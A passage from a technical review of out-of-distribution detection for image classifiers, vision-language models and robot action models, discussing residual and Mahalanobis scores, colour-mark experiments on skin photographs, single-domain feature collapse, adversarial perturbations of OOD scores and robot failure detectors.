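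CLIP identified 8.9% of the Lego bricks correctly from class names such as "Plate 1×2" and "Brick 1×3". With 16 example images per class, the team's method, which combines the text subspace with an image classifier, reached 85.4%. The embeddings therefore differ between bricks, but mostly along directions that the names don't cover. An unfamiliar brick might well show up in the complement of the text span, where MCM can't detect it directly. A new car model would more likely differ inside the span, so a text-span residual could miss it.

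These inferences need caution because the complement often has many more dimensions than the text subspace, which gives it an advantage on datasets with few classes. Also, a direction that doesn't help distinguish known cars could still help detect a photograph of something other than a car.

Goswami and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to how well the image and text subspaces align. They measure alignment as the average cosine of the principal angles between the subspace spanned by the class texts and the one spanned by the class means of the images. The average is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. But large subspaces overlap even when their contents are unrelated. SUN397 has 397 classes, and two 397-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space share at least 282 dimensions, so its average can't be below 0.71. The table lists the reported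 values beside the approximate average for two random subspaces of the same sizes.

| Dataset | Classes | Reported alignment | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.83 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.55 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.39 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.38 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.12 |

The reported values mostly follow the number of classes. EuroSAT's value, for a dataset the team considers badly aligned, exceeds the random value by more than Stanford Cars' does. These values are not a reliable basis for deciding whether novelty will lie inside or outside the text span. Comparing the accuracy of the embedding's parts inside and outside the span on labelled ID images is a more direct check.

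### What earlier layers add

An encoder's later layers can produce similar vectors for images that its earlier layers distinguish. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier layers help zero-shot detection. They passed the vector from each layer of CLIP's image encoder through the model's final projection and computed an MCM score from the result. For image-only encoders, they used the classifier's largest softmax probability.

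Single earlier layers rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, worked better for CLIP, and combinations of three to six layers gave the largest gains. To choose a combination without OOD images, the team drew a histogram of the averaged scores on unlabelled ID images and computed its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b,$$

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. They chose the combination with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose ID scores bunch together most. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as ID.

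| CLIP encoder | Layers | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | last only | 33.9% | 41.0% | 46.7% | 60.9% | 45.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | several | 12.0% | 29.0% | 35.7% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | last only | 30.7% | 37.4% | 43.7% | 57.3% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | several | 16.0% | 45.6% | 35.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |

The average fell by 16.6 points on ViT-B/32 and 11.6 on ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, results got worse on SUN but much better on Textures. On ViT-B/32, the combined score did better on SUN than on Textures, so the SUN and Textures values in the last row may be swapped, which would not affect the averages.

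These gains are larger than those from editing CLIP's weights with SeTAR, and they show that the final embedding lacks some useful information about novelty. The method doesn't test whether a residual would recover this information, because it uses only similarities to class texts and ignores any component outside their span at every layer.

The benefit depended on the encoder, as detector rankings did in the CLIP benchmarks. Supervised ViTs hardly improved. With CLIP ViT-L/14 and PE-Core, FPR95 rose as the team averaged more layers, and SigLIP2 improved less reliably than the smaller CLIP models. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to layers that hold different information but still tend to predict the same class. When the layers' predictions differ or are nearly uniform, averaging can add more noise than information.

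The entropy rule has a weakness, because tightly clustered ID scores are useful only if OOD scores lie elsewhere. An early layer that assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes gives almost the same score to every image. Including that layer can lower the entropy without helping to separate ID from OOD images.

Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on medical images in *CLASP*, using UniMedCLIP, a medical CLIP-type model, and MIDOG, a collection of tissue images from several sources. Across many combinations of layers, the entropy on ID images was only weakly related to AUROC on the near-OOD sets. Rai and colleagues had earlier refined the rule for medical models by estimating the entropy at several resolutions, but the underlying problem remains because the estimate still uses only ID scores.

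CLASP selects layers by how much they add to one another:

1. Start with the last layer. Rank the others by how much their similarities to the class texts add to what the layers already ranked reveal about the image embedding.
2. Go down the ranking and keep a layer if it contributes visual directions that stay stable when the user leaves out part of the ID data. Stop at the first layer that contributes none.
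3. Record the similarity to every class text at each chosen layer, instead of only the largest.
4. Add the first 32 principal components of the chosen layers' image embeddings.
5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the combined vector from the ID mean.

The third step keeps information that MCM discards. An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has the same MCM score as one with similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, but the second pattern may never occur among ID images. CLASP drops the PCA residual in its fourth step, whereas MaRS scores only what its reconstruction leaves out.

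With UniMedCLIP, CLASP reached an AUROC of 87.5% on MIDOG's near-OOD sets, far higher than confidence-based scores did. Dominant visual directions and text similarities were enough to detect many of these shifts without a residual. The near-OOD images differ from the ID images in both content and recording conditions, so it is unclear which difference CLASP detected. With BioMedCLIP, another medical model, a Mahalanobis distance on visual features alone outperformed full CLASP.

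The best number of layers also depended on the shift. Islam and colleagues found that adding layers helped on MIDOG until performance levelled off, while fewer layers worked better for chest X-rays with unfamiliar findings. CLASP selects its layers using only ID images, so its selection does not depend on the shift.

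## Experiments on novelty that lies along dominant directions

A shift inside the principal space leaves the residual unchanged, but we can't tell from the algebra how often real novel images shift that way. We can't tell from benchmarks either, because their test sets differ from the in-distribution (ID) images in many ways at once. Experiments that change one property of the images or the training data give better evidence.

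### Coloured ink on skin photographs

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unfamiliar mark is easier to detect when its colour is similar to that of the part of the image a classifier relies on. The researchers trained networks on photographs without ink or colour charts to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. They then tested the networks on photographs with ink marks or colour charts, which are coloured patches near the lesion. The average lesion is reddish brown, so red ink resembles it more than black, green or purple ink does.

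Researchers usually expect OOD inputs to be easier to detect the less they look like the training data. The team found the opposite for marks that are hard to detect. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

The study covered 40 detectors in 3,795 settings and seven benchmarks, which used photographs of skin, pills and metal nuts, and chest X-rays. The team labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the mark. They report that Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. The table gives AUROC on skin photographs by colour group, averaged over 25 ResNet-18 networks.

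| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Residual | 66.0% | 58.3% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| NuSA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Largest softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

Averaged over ink and charts, a dissimilar colour lowered AUROC by 7.1 points for the 17 feature-based detectors, but by only 1.5 points for the 13 detectors that use the network's output or penultimate layer, including ViM. NuSA is feature-based, yet its AUROC did not fall on ink. It did little better than chance on the charts, though, so being unaffected by colour doesn't make it a good detector. Residual did badly on ink of every colour.

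The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Only 22 photographs have red ink alone, compared with 2,342 that have one of the other colours. Training 25 networks averages out differences between networks, but all of them are tested on the same 22 photographs. By the usual formula, an AUROC of 77% from 22 OOD images has a standard error of about six percentage points. The chart images are more numerous, with 947 in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones, and on these the gap for Mahalanobis distance is only 1.3 points.

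The team also used the OOD images themselves to choose the best setting for each kind of mark. This choice matters a lot, since at some layers of the ResNet-18, Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black.

The industrial images are too few to add much evidence. Residual's score fell from 86.1% on pills with red ink to 69.0% on pills with yellow ink, and NuSA's fell from 80.6% to 73.2%, but these results come from only 12 red and six yellow marks. For the metal nuts, the paper measured blue as closer than black to the metal's colour, but its results tables list black as the similar colour.

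### Swapping colours and retraining

Red charts might appear in photographs that are easy to detect for other reasons. To check, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture, turning red, orange and yellow charts black and giving the others the average lesion colour. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8% for the charts turned black and rose from 95.4% to 96.1% for those given the lesion colour. Both changes are consistent with the effect, but small.

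Residual's AUROC fell by more than 20 points in both cases, to 67.2% for the black charts and 69.9% for the lesion-coloured ones. Similarity to the lesion could explain the 2.7-point difference between them, but not the much larger fall in both. Perhaps Residual had responded to how vivid the original colours were.

An experiment on chest X-rays changed the training data instead. The networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region. The team trained one group on the original X-rays and another on copies with darkened hearts, then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. For networks trained on bright hearts, AUROC with Mahalanobis distance fell by 6.3% on average from the brightest squares to the darkest. For networks trained on dark hearts, it fell by 4.3% from the darkest squares to the brightest. The squares covered the same range of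 brightness in both cases, so the reversal must come from the training images. This is the study's best evidence that the features a network learns to recognise affect which novelties can be detected from its embeddings.

### Colour and variance

Anthony and colleagues suggest that differences in colour lie along high-variance directions, where Mahalanobis distance gives them little weight. To test this, they projected the embeddings of marked images onto each principal component of the training data. If $A_k$ is the AUROC for telling similar from dissimilar colours by their coordinates on component k, the colour sensitivity of that component is

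$$I_k=\max(A_k,\,1-A_k).$$

A value of 0.5 means that the component doesn't separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. At an early layer of the ResNet-18, the rank correlation between colour sensitivity and variance was 0.47 for the ink images, so dominant directions tended to carry more of the colour difference, but with many exceptions.

However, the measurement compares marked images with one another, not with clean skin, so black and red ink could differ from each other along a dominant direction while both differ from clean skin along a low-variance one. The correlation also comes from an early layer, whereas most residual tests on vision-language models (VLMs) use vectors taken near the encoder's output.

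The explanation is also incomplete, because dividing by a large variance explains why the unusual colour of black ink adds little to the distance, but not why black ink scores lower than red ink. If both marks had the same effect in every other direction, an extra shift along a dominant direction would still raise the average distance slightly. Therefore, either red ink must also cause larger shifts along other directions, or black ink must move images closer to the ID mean along some directions. A network trained on lesions may have more features that respond to lesion-like colours.

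### Removing the colour-sensitive directions

The team then removed the five components with the highest colour sensitivity, which they call the nuisance subspace. If the columns of U are these components and F is a feature vector, the detectors receive $(I-UU^{\top})F$ instead of F. This is the same operation as taking a PCA residual, but the team chose the directions using colour-labelled OOD images instead of variance alone. They selected these directions on the charts and tested them on ink.

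| Score | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, before | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 75.8% |
| Length of the feature vector | 75.1% | 75.3% | 52.9% | 74.5% |
| Negative-aware norm | 75.6% | 75.3% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

Removing five directions nearly closed the gap between colours for Mahalanobis distance by improving detection of the dissimilar ink, but it harmed XOOD-M. Removing ten lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC to 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for the others, and removing 20 brought both below 50%. A user without OOD images would have no obvious way to know that five was the right number.

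The improvement shows that evidence of black, green and purple ink remained after the projection, so it didn't lie only in the five dominant directions removed. Variation along those directions seems to have masked it. Masking is a milder problem than an input having no residual at all, because a better score can recover the masked evidence.

A plain residual might not be that better score. Residual discards the leading 2, 10 or 20 components, depending on the setting, but its AUROC on dissimilar ink was only 58.3%. Mahalanobis distance may do better because it gives low-variance directions more weight, as MaRS does. But the comparison is indirect, because the two scores may use different layers and the team reports no Residual result after the projection.

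Anthony and colleagues left out CLIP and similar models to avoid data leakage, because those models were probably trained on these public images or on similar marks. Any conclusion about VLMs is therefore an inference from the results. CLIP's embeddings also have dominant directions that could mask small changes, but CLIP was trained on a far wider range of colours and objects than a lesion classifier.

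### Training on a single domain

Training can also shrink a shift until little of it remains in any direction. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. Every class shares the same sensor and general appearance, so knowing that an image came from a satellite doesn't help to tell a forest from a river. The classification loss therefore gives the network no reason to represent that information, and weight decay discourages unnecessary features. The researchers call the result domain-sensitivity collapse.

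A linear model for two classes illustrates how a learned representation can miss a change in the input. The input is x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is unrelated to the class. The representation is Ax for some matrix A. With a penalty on the size of A, the best solution ignores every direction perpendicular to a, because those directions add to the penalty without improving classification. A shift δ perpendicular to a then gives Aδ = 0, so the shifted input has the same representation as the original.

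To measure collapse in real networks, they use the effective rank of the ID covariance matrix. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction i, then

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Three directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 3. If one direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the other two for 5% each, the effective rank is about 1.5.

The team trained ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets. On six of them, the effective rank of the embeddings was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For instance, it was 8.1 for satellite images from seven classes. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of household waste, vary much more within each class, and their effective ranks were about 62 and 13 times the number of classes.

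*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a more extreme result. In an idealised form of single-domain training, the embedding keeps no information about domain features, so no score computed from it could use them. The real networks kept some of this information. In 38 of 40 train–test splits, Yang and colleagues found that OOD images had a larger average component outside the class subspace than ID images did, and a residual test could still measure this difference.

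Their theory of why detectors fail is less convincing than these measurements. Let τ² bound the average squared length of the part of an embedding outside the class subspace, and let ε be the difference between ID and OOD embeddings inside it. Their theorem bounds the difference between the distributions of nearest-neighbour distances for ID and OOD images by ε + 4τ², where the difference is how far these distances must shift on average to turn one distribution into the other.

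The following example violates this bound. Suppose every ID image coincides with a training image, and every OOD image has the same position inside the class subspace as some training image but lies 0.1 outside the subspace. The neighbour distances, 0 and 0.1, differ by more than the bound, which is 0.04 for ε = 0 and τ = 0.1. The proof's first step supports a term proportional to τ, not τ². More importantly, the detector in this example separates the two groups perfectly. A small difference in scores hurts detection only if the ID scores vary by a similar amount, and the theorem doesn't include that variation.

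The benchmark results also suggest that some of the signal remains. Yang and colleagues use the OpenOOD v1.5 definition of FPR95, which counts ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. On images from other domains, FPR95 was 25.6% for Mahalanobis distance, 26.4% for ViM and 52.7% for energy. The scores that use directions outside the main class evidence still did much better than energy, which uses only logits.

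### Restoring what training removed

The proposed remedy, Teacher-Guided Training, uses features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on diverse images without labels. It works as follows:

1. Compute DINOv2's embedding u(x) for each training image, the mean embedding of each class, and the overall mean μ.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. If P projects onto those directions, the remaining part is $u_{\mathrm{dom}}=(I-P)(u(x)-\mu)$.
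3. Train the classifier as usual, but add a small network that predicts the direction of $u_{\mathrm{dom}}$ from the classifier's own features. The extra loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the small network after training, and apply any OOD score to the classifier.

The extra loss trains the classifier to keep information about style and recording conditions that isn't needed to predict the class labels. The table gives FPR95, defined the same way and averaged over the eight datasets. The new classes come from the same domain as the training images but don't appear in them.

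| Network | Score | Other domains | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, guided training | Mahalanobis | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ViM | 26.4% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, guided training | ViM | 15.7% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2, ordinary fine-tuning | Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, guided fine-tuning | Mahalanobis | 21.5% | 64.2% |
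| DINOv2, unchanged | Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Guided training nearly halved the Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains, and the effective rank of the ResNet-50 embeddings rose in 39 of 40 splits. Classification accuracy was mostly stable, though it fell by 4.1 points on a dataset of yoga poses. New classes remained hard to detect, with an FPR95 near 60% even after the improvement.

The DINOv2 results are the most relevant to VLMs. Fine-tuning on a single domain raised FPR95 on other domains from 1.1% to 22.3%, so broad pre-training didn't prevent this. Guided training barely helped, perhaps because the fine-tuned network had started from the same model that supplied its targets. Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on one kind of medical image might remove domain information in the same way, but the study doesn't include a CLIP-type model.

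The unchanged DINOv2 encoder recognised other domains almost perfectly but was worse than any of the classifiers at detecting new classes within the same domain.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The ink and single-domain experiments both suggest that an encoder represents novelty through features it learned for other purposes. The familiarity hypothesis, from 2022, similarly holds that detectors using the largest logit work mainly because novel images lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones.

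Some of the evidence comes from counting the features whose activation exceeds a fixed level. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten such features, while images of the other four had about six.

A more detailed test used photographs of everyday objects, with eight classes known to the classifier and seven novel. Proponents of the hypothesis blurred the object in each known image to find out which features depended on it. They then traced the fall in the logits of novel images to individual features. Nearly all the variation in the OOD score came from features that normally respond to a known object and support its class. For the most novel-looking image, these features accounted for 6.2 of a total fall of about 7.5.

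The hypothesis also implies that hiding a familiar object should make an image look novel. When the researchers blurred the objects in the known images, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%. If the hypothesis is right, learning more features should also improve detection. Training on 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes raised AUROC from 76% to 89% for telling ten known classes from ten novel ones.

The proponents also expected the largest logit to beat Mahalanobis distance, because Mahalanobis distance includes features that are irrelevant to the class. The largest logit did much better on their convolutional networks, by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10. But on the fine-tuned CLIP encoders that Janiak and colleagues tested, Mahalanobis distance did better, with a much lower FPR95. The advantage of logits seems to depend on the network, even if the account of missing features is right.

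When an image lacks familiar features, its embedding can shift without changing the residual. In the earlier cloud of four classes, one class is centred at (14, 0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1.4 along the first axis. An image with half the usual evidence for this class might lie at (7, 0, 0). Its residual is zero, and its in-subspace distance, T², is only 0.49, lower than for most ID images. Yet it lies five standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so a class-wise distance would flag it.

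This pattern can't appear in quite the same form in CLIP's final embeddings, because scaling each vector to length one removes any uniform drop in activation. Missing features could still turn the vector away from the class text embeddings, which would lower the similarities that text-based scores use.

The hypothesis also predicts that a familiar object can hide a novel one in the same picture, because the familiar object activates its usual features. Consistent with this, PRISM confidently accepted a giant clam as in-distribution in a photo that also showed a snorkel. A residual might detect the clam, but only if the encoder represents it along some direction outside the principal space.

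### Scoring what the encoder leaves unexplained

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept the hypothesis and add a score for content that the encoder doesn't represent well. In one of their examples, rockets are normal and aeroplanes are anomalies. The two lie close together in the embedding space, so a score based on familiar features can rate an aeroplane as normal.

They use a B-cos network, a type of network whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map. For an image x, this map gives an explanation w(x), a vector of the same size as the input. Training encourages w(x) to line up with the parts of the input that produce the output. The novelty score is

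$$G(x)=1-\frac{w(x)^{\top}x}{\lVert w(x)\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the explanation covers only the first. For the input (3, 0.5) and the explanation (3, 0), the cosine is 0.99 and the novelty score is 0.01. If the second coordinate grows to 4, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the score rises to 0.4. The score resembles a residual measured in the input instead of the embedding, so it can in principle detect content that is missing from the embedding.

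The full method adds this score to a familiarity score, which is the sum of the distances to the two nearest normal training images. Sivaprasad and Fritz tested it on eight benchmarks, treating each class in turn as normal. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks and an average AUROC of 95.3%, compared with 93.8% for the best earlier method. But the eight results they list for their method average 94.6%, which would halve the lead.

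The gain was clearest on a test with CIFAR-10 classes as normal and similar CIFAR-100 classes as anomalies, where AUROC rose from 89.4% to 91.1%. On photographs of industrial defects, the method reached 89.3%, well below the 99.1% of PatchCore, which compares local image features.

The method also needs some knowledge of what kind of novelty to expect, since the researchers measured unexplained content at the input for surface defects, at a middle layer for very different objects and near the output for similar ones. It relies on B-cos networks, so a user can't simply apply it to an existing CLIP model. Unexplained content also needn't be novel, because an encoder may ignore ordinary backgrounds too.

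### Inputs optimised to look familiar

A novel image may resemble familiar ones by chance, but an attacker can also alter it to lower its OOD score. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, this should be easy, because raising the logit of any one class is enough. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines such attacks on scores such as the largest softmax probability.

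In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) measured the effect with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. The CLIP score was an image's largest similarity to an ID class name minus its largest similarity to an OOD class name. The other scores used a large vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

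| Score | AUROC, original images | AUROC, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, ID and OOD class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the altered novel images tended to score as more familiar than real ID images. CLIP's score was the least robust of the four, even though CLIP was given the names of the OOD classes. Near-perfect results on unaltered images therefore did not predict robustness.

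Relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust, perhaps because moving an embedding closer to all the ID data at once lowers both distances that the method compares. Fort also found that averaging the scores of several detectors helped. The test used only 128 altered images, and a search better suited to relative Mahalanobis distance might lower its AUROC further.

Fort's study doesn't include a residual score. In principle, an alteration could move the embedding along dominant directions while reducing the residual or leaving it unchanged, much like the false meter readings in a power grid. Experiments are needed to show how easily changes to real pixels can do this.

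Some recent detectors identify deliberately altered images by the traces the changes leave in a VLM's embeddings. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes two of them, GAD-VLP and GeoDetect. Both use measures such as neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and local density. GeoDetect relies on altered images leaving the region that ordinary embeddings occupy. If they leave it along low-variance directions, a residual should also help detect them.

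Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead compare each image with a fixed list of general text prompts. They summarise the pattern of similarities, its distance from the usual pattern for clean images, and its stability when the image changes slightly. A small network then classifies the image as clean or altered. The method worked better than the geometric detectors they tested and remained fairly effective against kinds of alteration absent from its training data.

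These methods recover some ability to detect altered images, but they don't restore the detection performance lost in Fort's study. Their main tests use images altered to change CLIP's predicted class, whereas Fort altered images to lower the OOD score itself. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector also learns from examples of altered images, which an ordinary OOD detector doesn't have. Their study includes a harder test, with images altered to fool both the detector and the classifier.

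### Which remedies fit which failures

Adding T² helps only with large shifts along dominant directions, so it can miss an image that merely lacks familiar features. It also didn't solve the ink problem, since Mahalanobis distance includes T² and still did poorly on dissimilar colours.

Class-wise and neighbour distances can also detect images that fall between the known classes. On dissimilar ink, neighbour distance reached 70.1%, compared with 63.6% for Mahalanobis distance, but its gap between red and other ink was even larger (15.6 points). When large variation masks a small shift, it may be better to scale the two subspaces separately, as D-KNN does, or to weight each direction.

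Using several layers brought little benefit in the ink experiments, although it can recover differences that later layers lose. A version of Mahalanobis distance that combines groups of layers scored 77.4% on red ink and 63.7% on other colours, almost identical to the best single layer. Layers from the same network may share a bias toward lesion-like colours.

Changing the representation is the only one of these remedies that can restore information missing from every layer, but its effects are hard to predict. When Anthony and colleagues slightly varied the colours of the training images, Residual's AUROC on a ViT rose from 80.7% to 96.8% for red ink and from 73.9% to 86.5% for other colours. On the ResNet-18, it fell from 66.0% to 60.2% for red ink and barely changed for other colours. Stronger colour changes reduced the ResNet-18's classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

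A detector can also avoid the classifier's representation. Anthony and colleagues report that DDPM-MSE, which reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, was the only method whose AUROC didn't drop on any of the three tests with skin photographs. It took almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance.

For single-domain classifiers, a less demanding option might be to run an unchanged, broadly trained encoder alongside the classifier. The encoder could check for unfamiliar domains and the classifier for unfamiliar classes. Yang and colleagues didn't test this combination. Each check would require running a second encoder, and the user would have to set the two thresholds jointly to keep false alarms down.

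## Trials in medical imaging, robotics and generative models

Users of real systems usually want to know whether an output will be wrong, which is different from whether the input is OOD. Few studies have tried residual tests in this setting. Of the trials below, only the preclinical imaging trial uses a residual. One robot system instead measures distance inside the principal space and discards the residual. The others use internal features in different ways but face many of the same practical problems.

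### PCA reconstruction in preclinical imaging

*Safeguarding Generative AI Applications in Preclinical Imaging through Hybrid Anomaly Detection* (Binda, Paneta and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built for two image-generating systems from BIOEMTECH, which makes scanners for small-animal research. Pose2Xray turns a photograph of a mouse into a synthetic X-ray that shows researchers where the anatomy lies in a scan. DosimetrEYE estimates a three-dimensional map of radiation dose from flat scans. An early version of Pose2Xray often produced inaccurate X-rays when the type of mouse or the imaging conditions changed, or when the object was a phantom, a test object that stands in for an animal.

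The detector has two parts. One fits a mixture of normal distributions to statistics of each image, such as entropy, median and variance, and flags unlikely images. The other, a plain residual test, fits a PCA to the CLIP embeddings of the training images, keeps the first r components, and flags a new image if its squared residual is large.

The team tried a range of values of r and kept the one for which the share of outliers among test images was closest to the share among training images. This guards against overfitting, because a PCA with many components fits the training images closely but leaves larger residuals on new ones. A threshold based on the training images then flags too many new images. For example, if the threshold flags 5% of training images, and it flags 20% of test images with r = 200 but 6% with r = 50, the team would choose r = 50.

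Matching the two shares doesn't show that the test detects anything, because a detector that flagged 5% of images at random would also match. If the test images include real outliers, the rule may even lead to a value of r that misses them.

Binda and colleagues show examples of flagged images and say that the detector made the systems commercially viable. They report no AUROC, false-alarm rate, check against expert labels or separate error rates for the two parts. The trial shows that a company can build a residual test into a product, but it doesn't measure how many bad images the test catches. The labelled tests by Di Salvo and colleagues are much better evidence on residuals in medical imaging. The preclinical detector also uses only CLIP's final embedding, although Islam and colleagues found that the best choice of layers for medical images depends on the shift.

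Pose2Xray, rather than CLIP, generates the X-ray, so it could fail on a photograph whose CLIP features are ordinary, for instance because the mouse is in an awkward pose.

### Learning to predict robot failures

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on generative VLMs to control robots. They take camera images and an instruction, and most produce a short series of movements called an action chunk. A robot can succeed at an unfamiliar task or fail at a familiar one, so detecting novelty is not enough to predict failure.

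*SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector trained on both successful and failed runs. At each step, a small network maps a feature vector from the VLA's last layer to a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running sum of these numbers. A second version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Neither version is a residual test, because the network learns which directions predict failure.

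The team tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on two simulated benchmarks and one VLA on a real robot arm. The robot-arm trial had 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Every test included some tasks that were not in the detector's training data.

One of the simulators, LIBERO, stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer. A detector that only measured run length would have scored perfectly. To prevent this, the team cut all runs of a task to the same length. The table shows average AUROC in simulation.

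| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.3% | 67.5% |
| PCA with clustering | 64.4% | 58.4% |

The distance scores also use failed runs, subtracting the distance to them from the distance to successful runs. Mahalanobis distance nearly matched SAFE on seen tasks but lost 13 points on unseen ones, perhaps because a new task moves the features whether or not the robot succeeds. On the real robot, no method had an AUROC above 64% on unseen tasks.

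A robot checks its score many times per run, so false alarms add up. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs with 50 checks would have at least one false alarm. *SAFE* handles this with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful calibration runs to set a threshold for the whole run. The threshold at time t is the average score μₜ plus a margin hₜ. The margins are wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

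This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. The team calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones. The false-alarm rate was close to α on two of the five benchmarks and above α on the other three.

### Detecting robot failures without failed examples

Failed robot runs are costly to collect and can be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to collect them by combining a distance between features with a check on the robot's planned movements.

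The VLAs in their study start from random noise and refine it into actions, so the features vary even when the camera image stays the same. The feature test removes this variation first:

1. Draw one sample of noise and use it every time.
2. Run the VLA on its fine-tuning data. For each position s in the action chunk, record the feature vector just before the last layer.
3. Compute the mean μₛ and covariance matrix Σₛ at each position.
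4. For a new observation with features fₛ, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance at each position and keep the largest.

The score is

$$\max_s\,(f_s-\mu_s)^{\top}(\Sigma_s+\varepsilon I)^{-1}(f_s-\mu_s),$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Along a direction with variance λᵢ, the score divides the squared deviation by λᵢ + ε. Where the variance is far above ε, this is almost the same as T². Where it is far below ε, the divisor is close to ε in every direction, so those terms add up to an ordinary squared residual divided by ε. The test therefore covers both the principal space and the residual, and the results don't show which of them detects the failures.

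The second test uses the overlap between action chunks. The VLA plans more movements than the robot carries out before the next plan, so successive plans cover some of the same moments. The test measures how much the plans differ over those moments, relative to the robot's speed, and smooths the result over time. The full detector raises an alarm if either test's score exceeds its threshold.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most failures with few false alarms. The real-task values are averages over six tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. A random detector's value depends on the share of runs that fail, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

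| Test | Feature distance | Action consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Real tasks, π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Simulation, X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Simulation, π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Action consistency alone had the highest average in every row, although Seligmann and colleagues argue that only combining it with the feature distance is reliable across tasks. The feature distance helps more with timing, because it can detect a failure before the robot's movements become erratic. On a measure of delay that also penalises false alarms and missed failures, the combination scored 0.18 in simulation with X-VLA, against 0.27 for action consistency alone (lower is better). With π0.5 the two were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. The feature distance also tended to do better when the robot kept repeating a failed movement or fell back on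 default actions.

Running both tests adds one to three milliseconds to each action chunk, and preparing the feature statistics took about an hour. Both tests can miss failures in which the features and movements look normal, such as when a robot stops too early with high confidence or does not follow its instruction.

### A robot that can abstain

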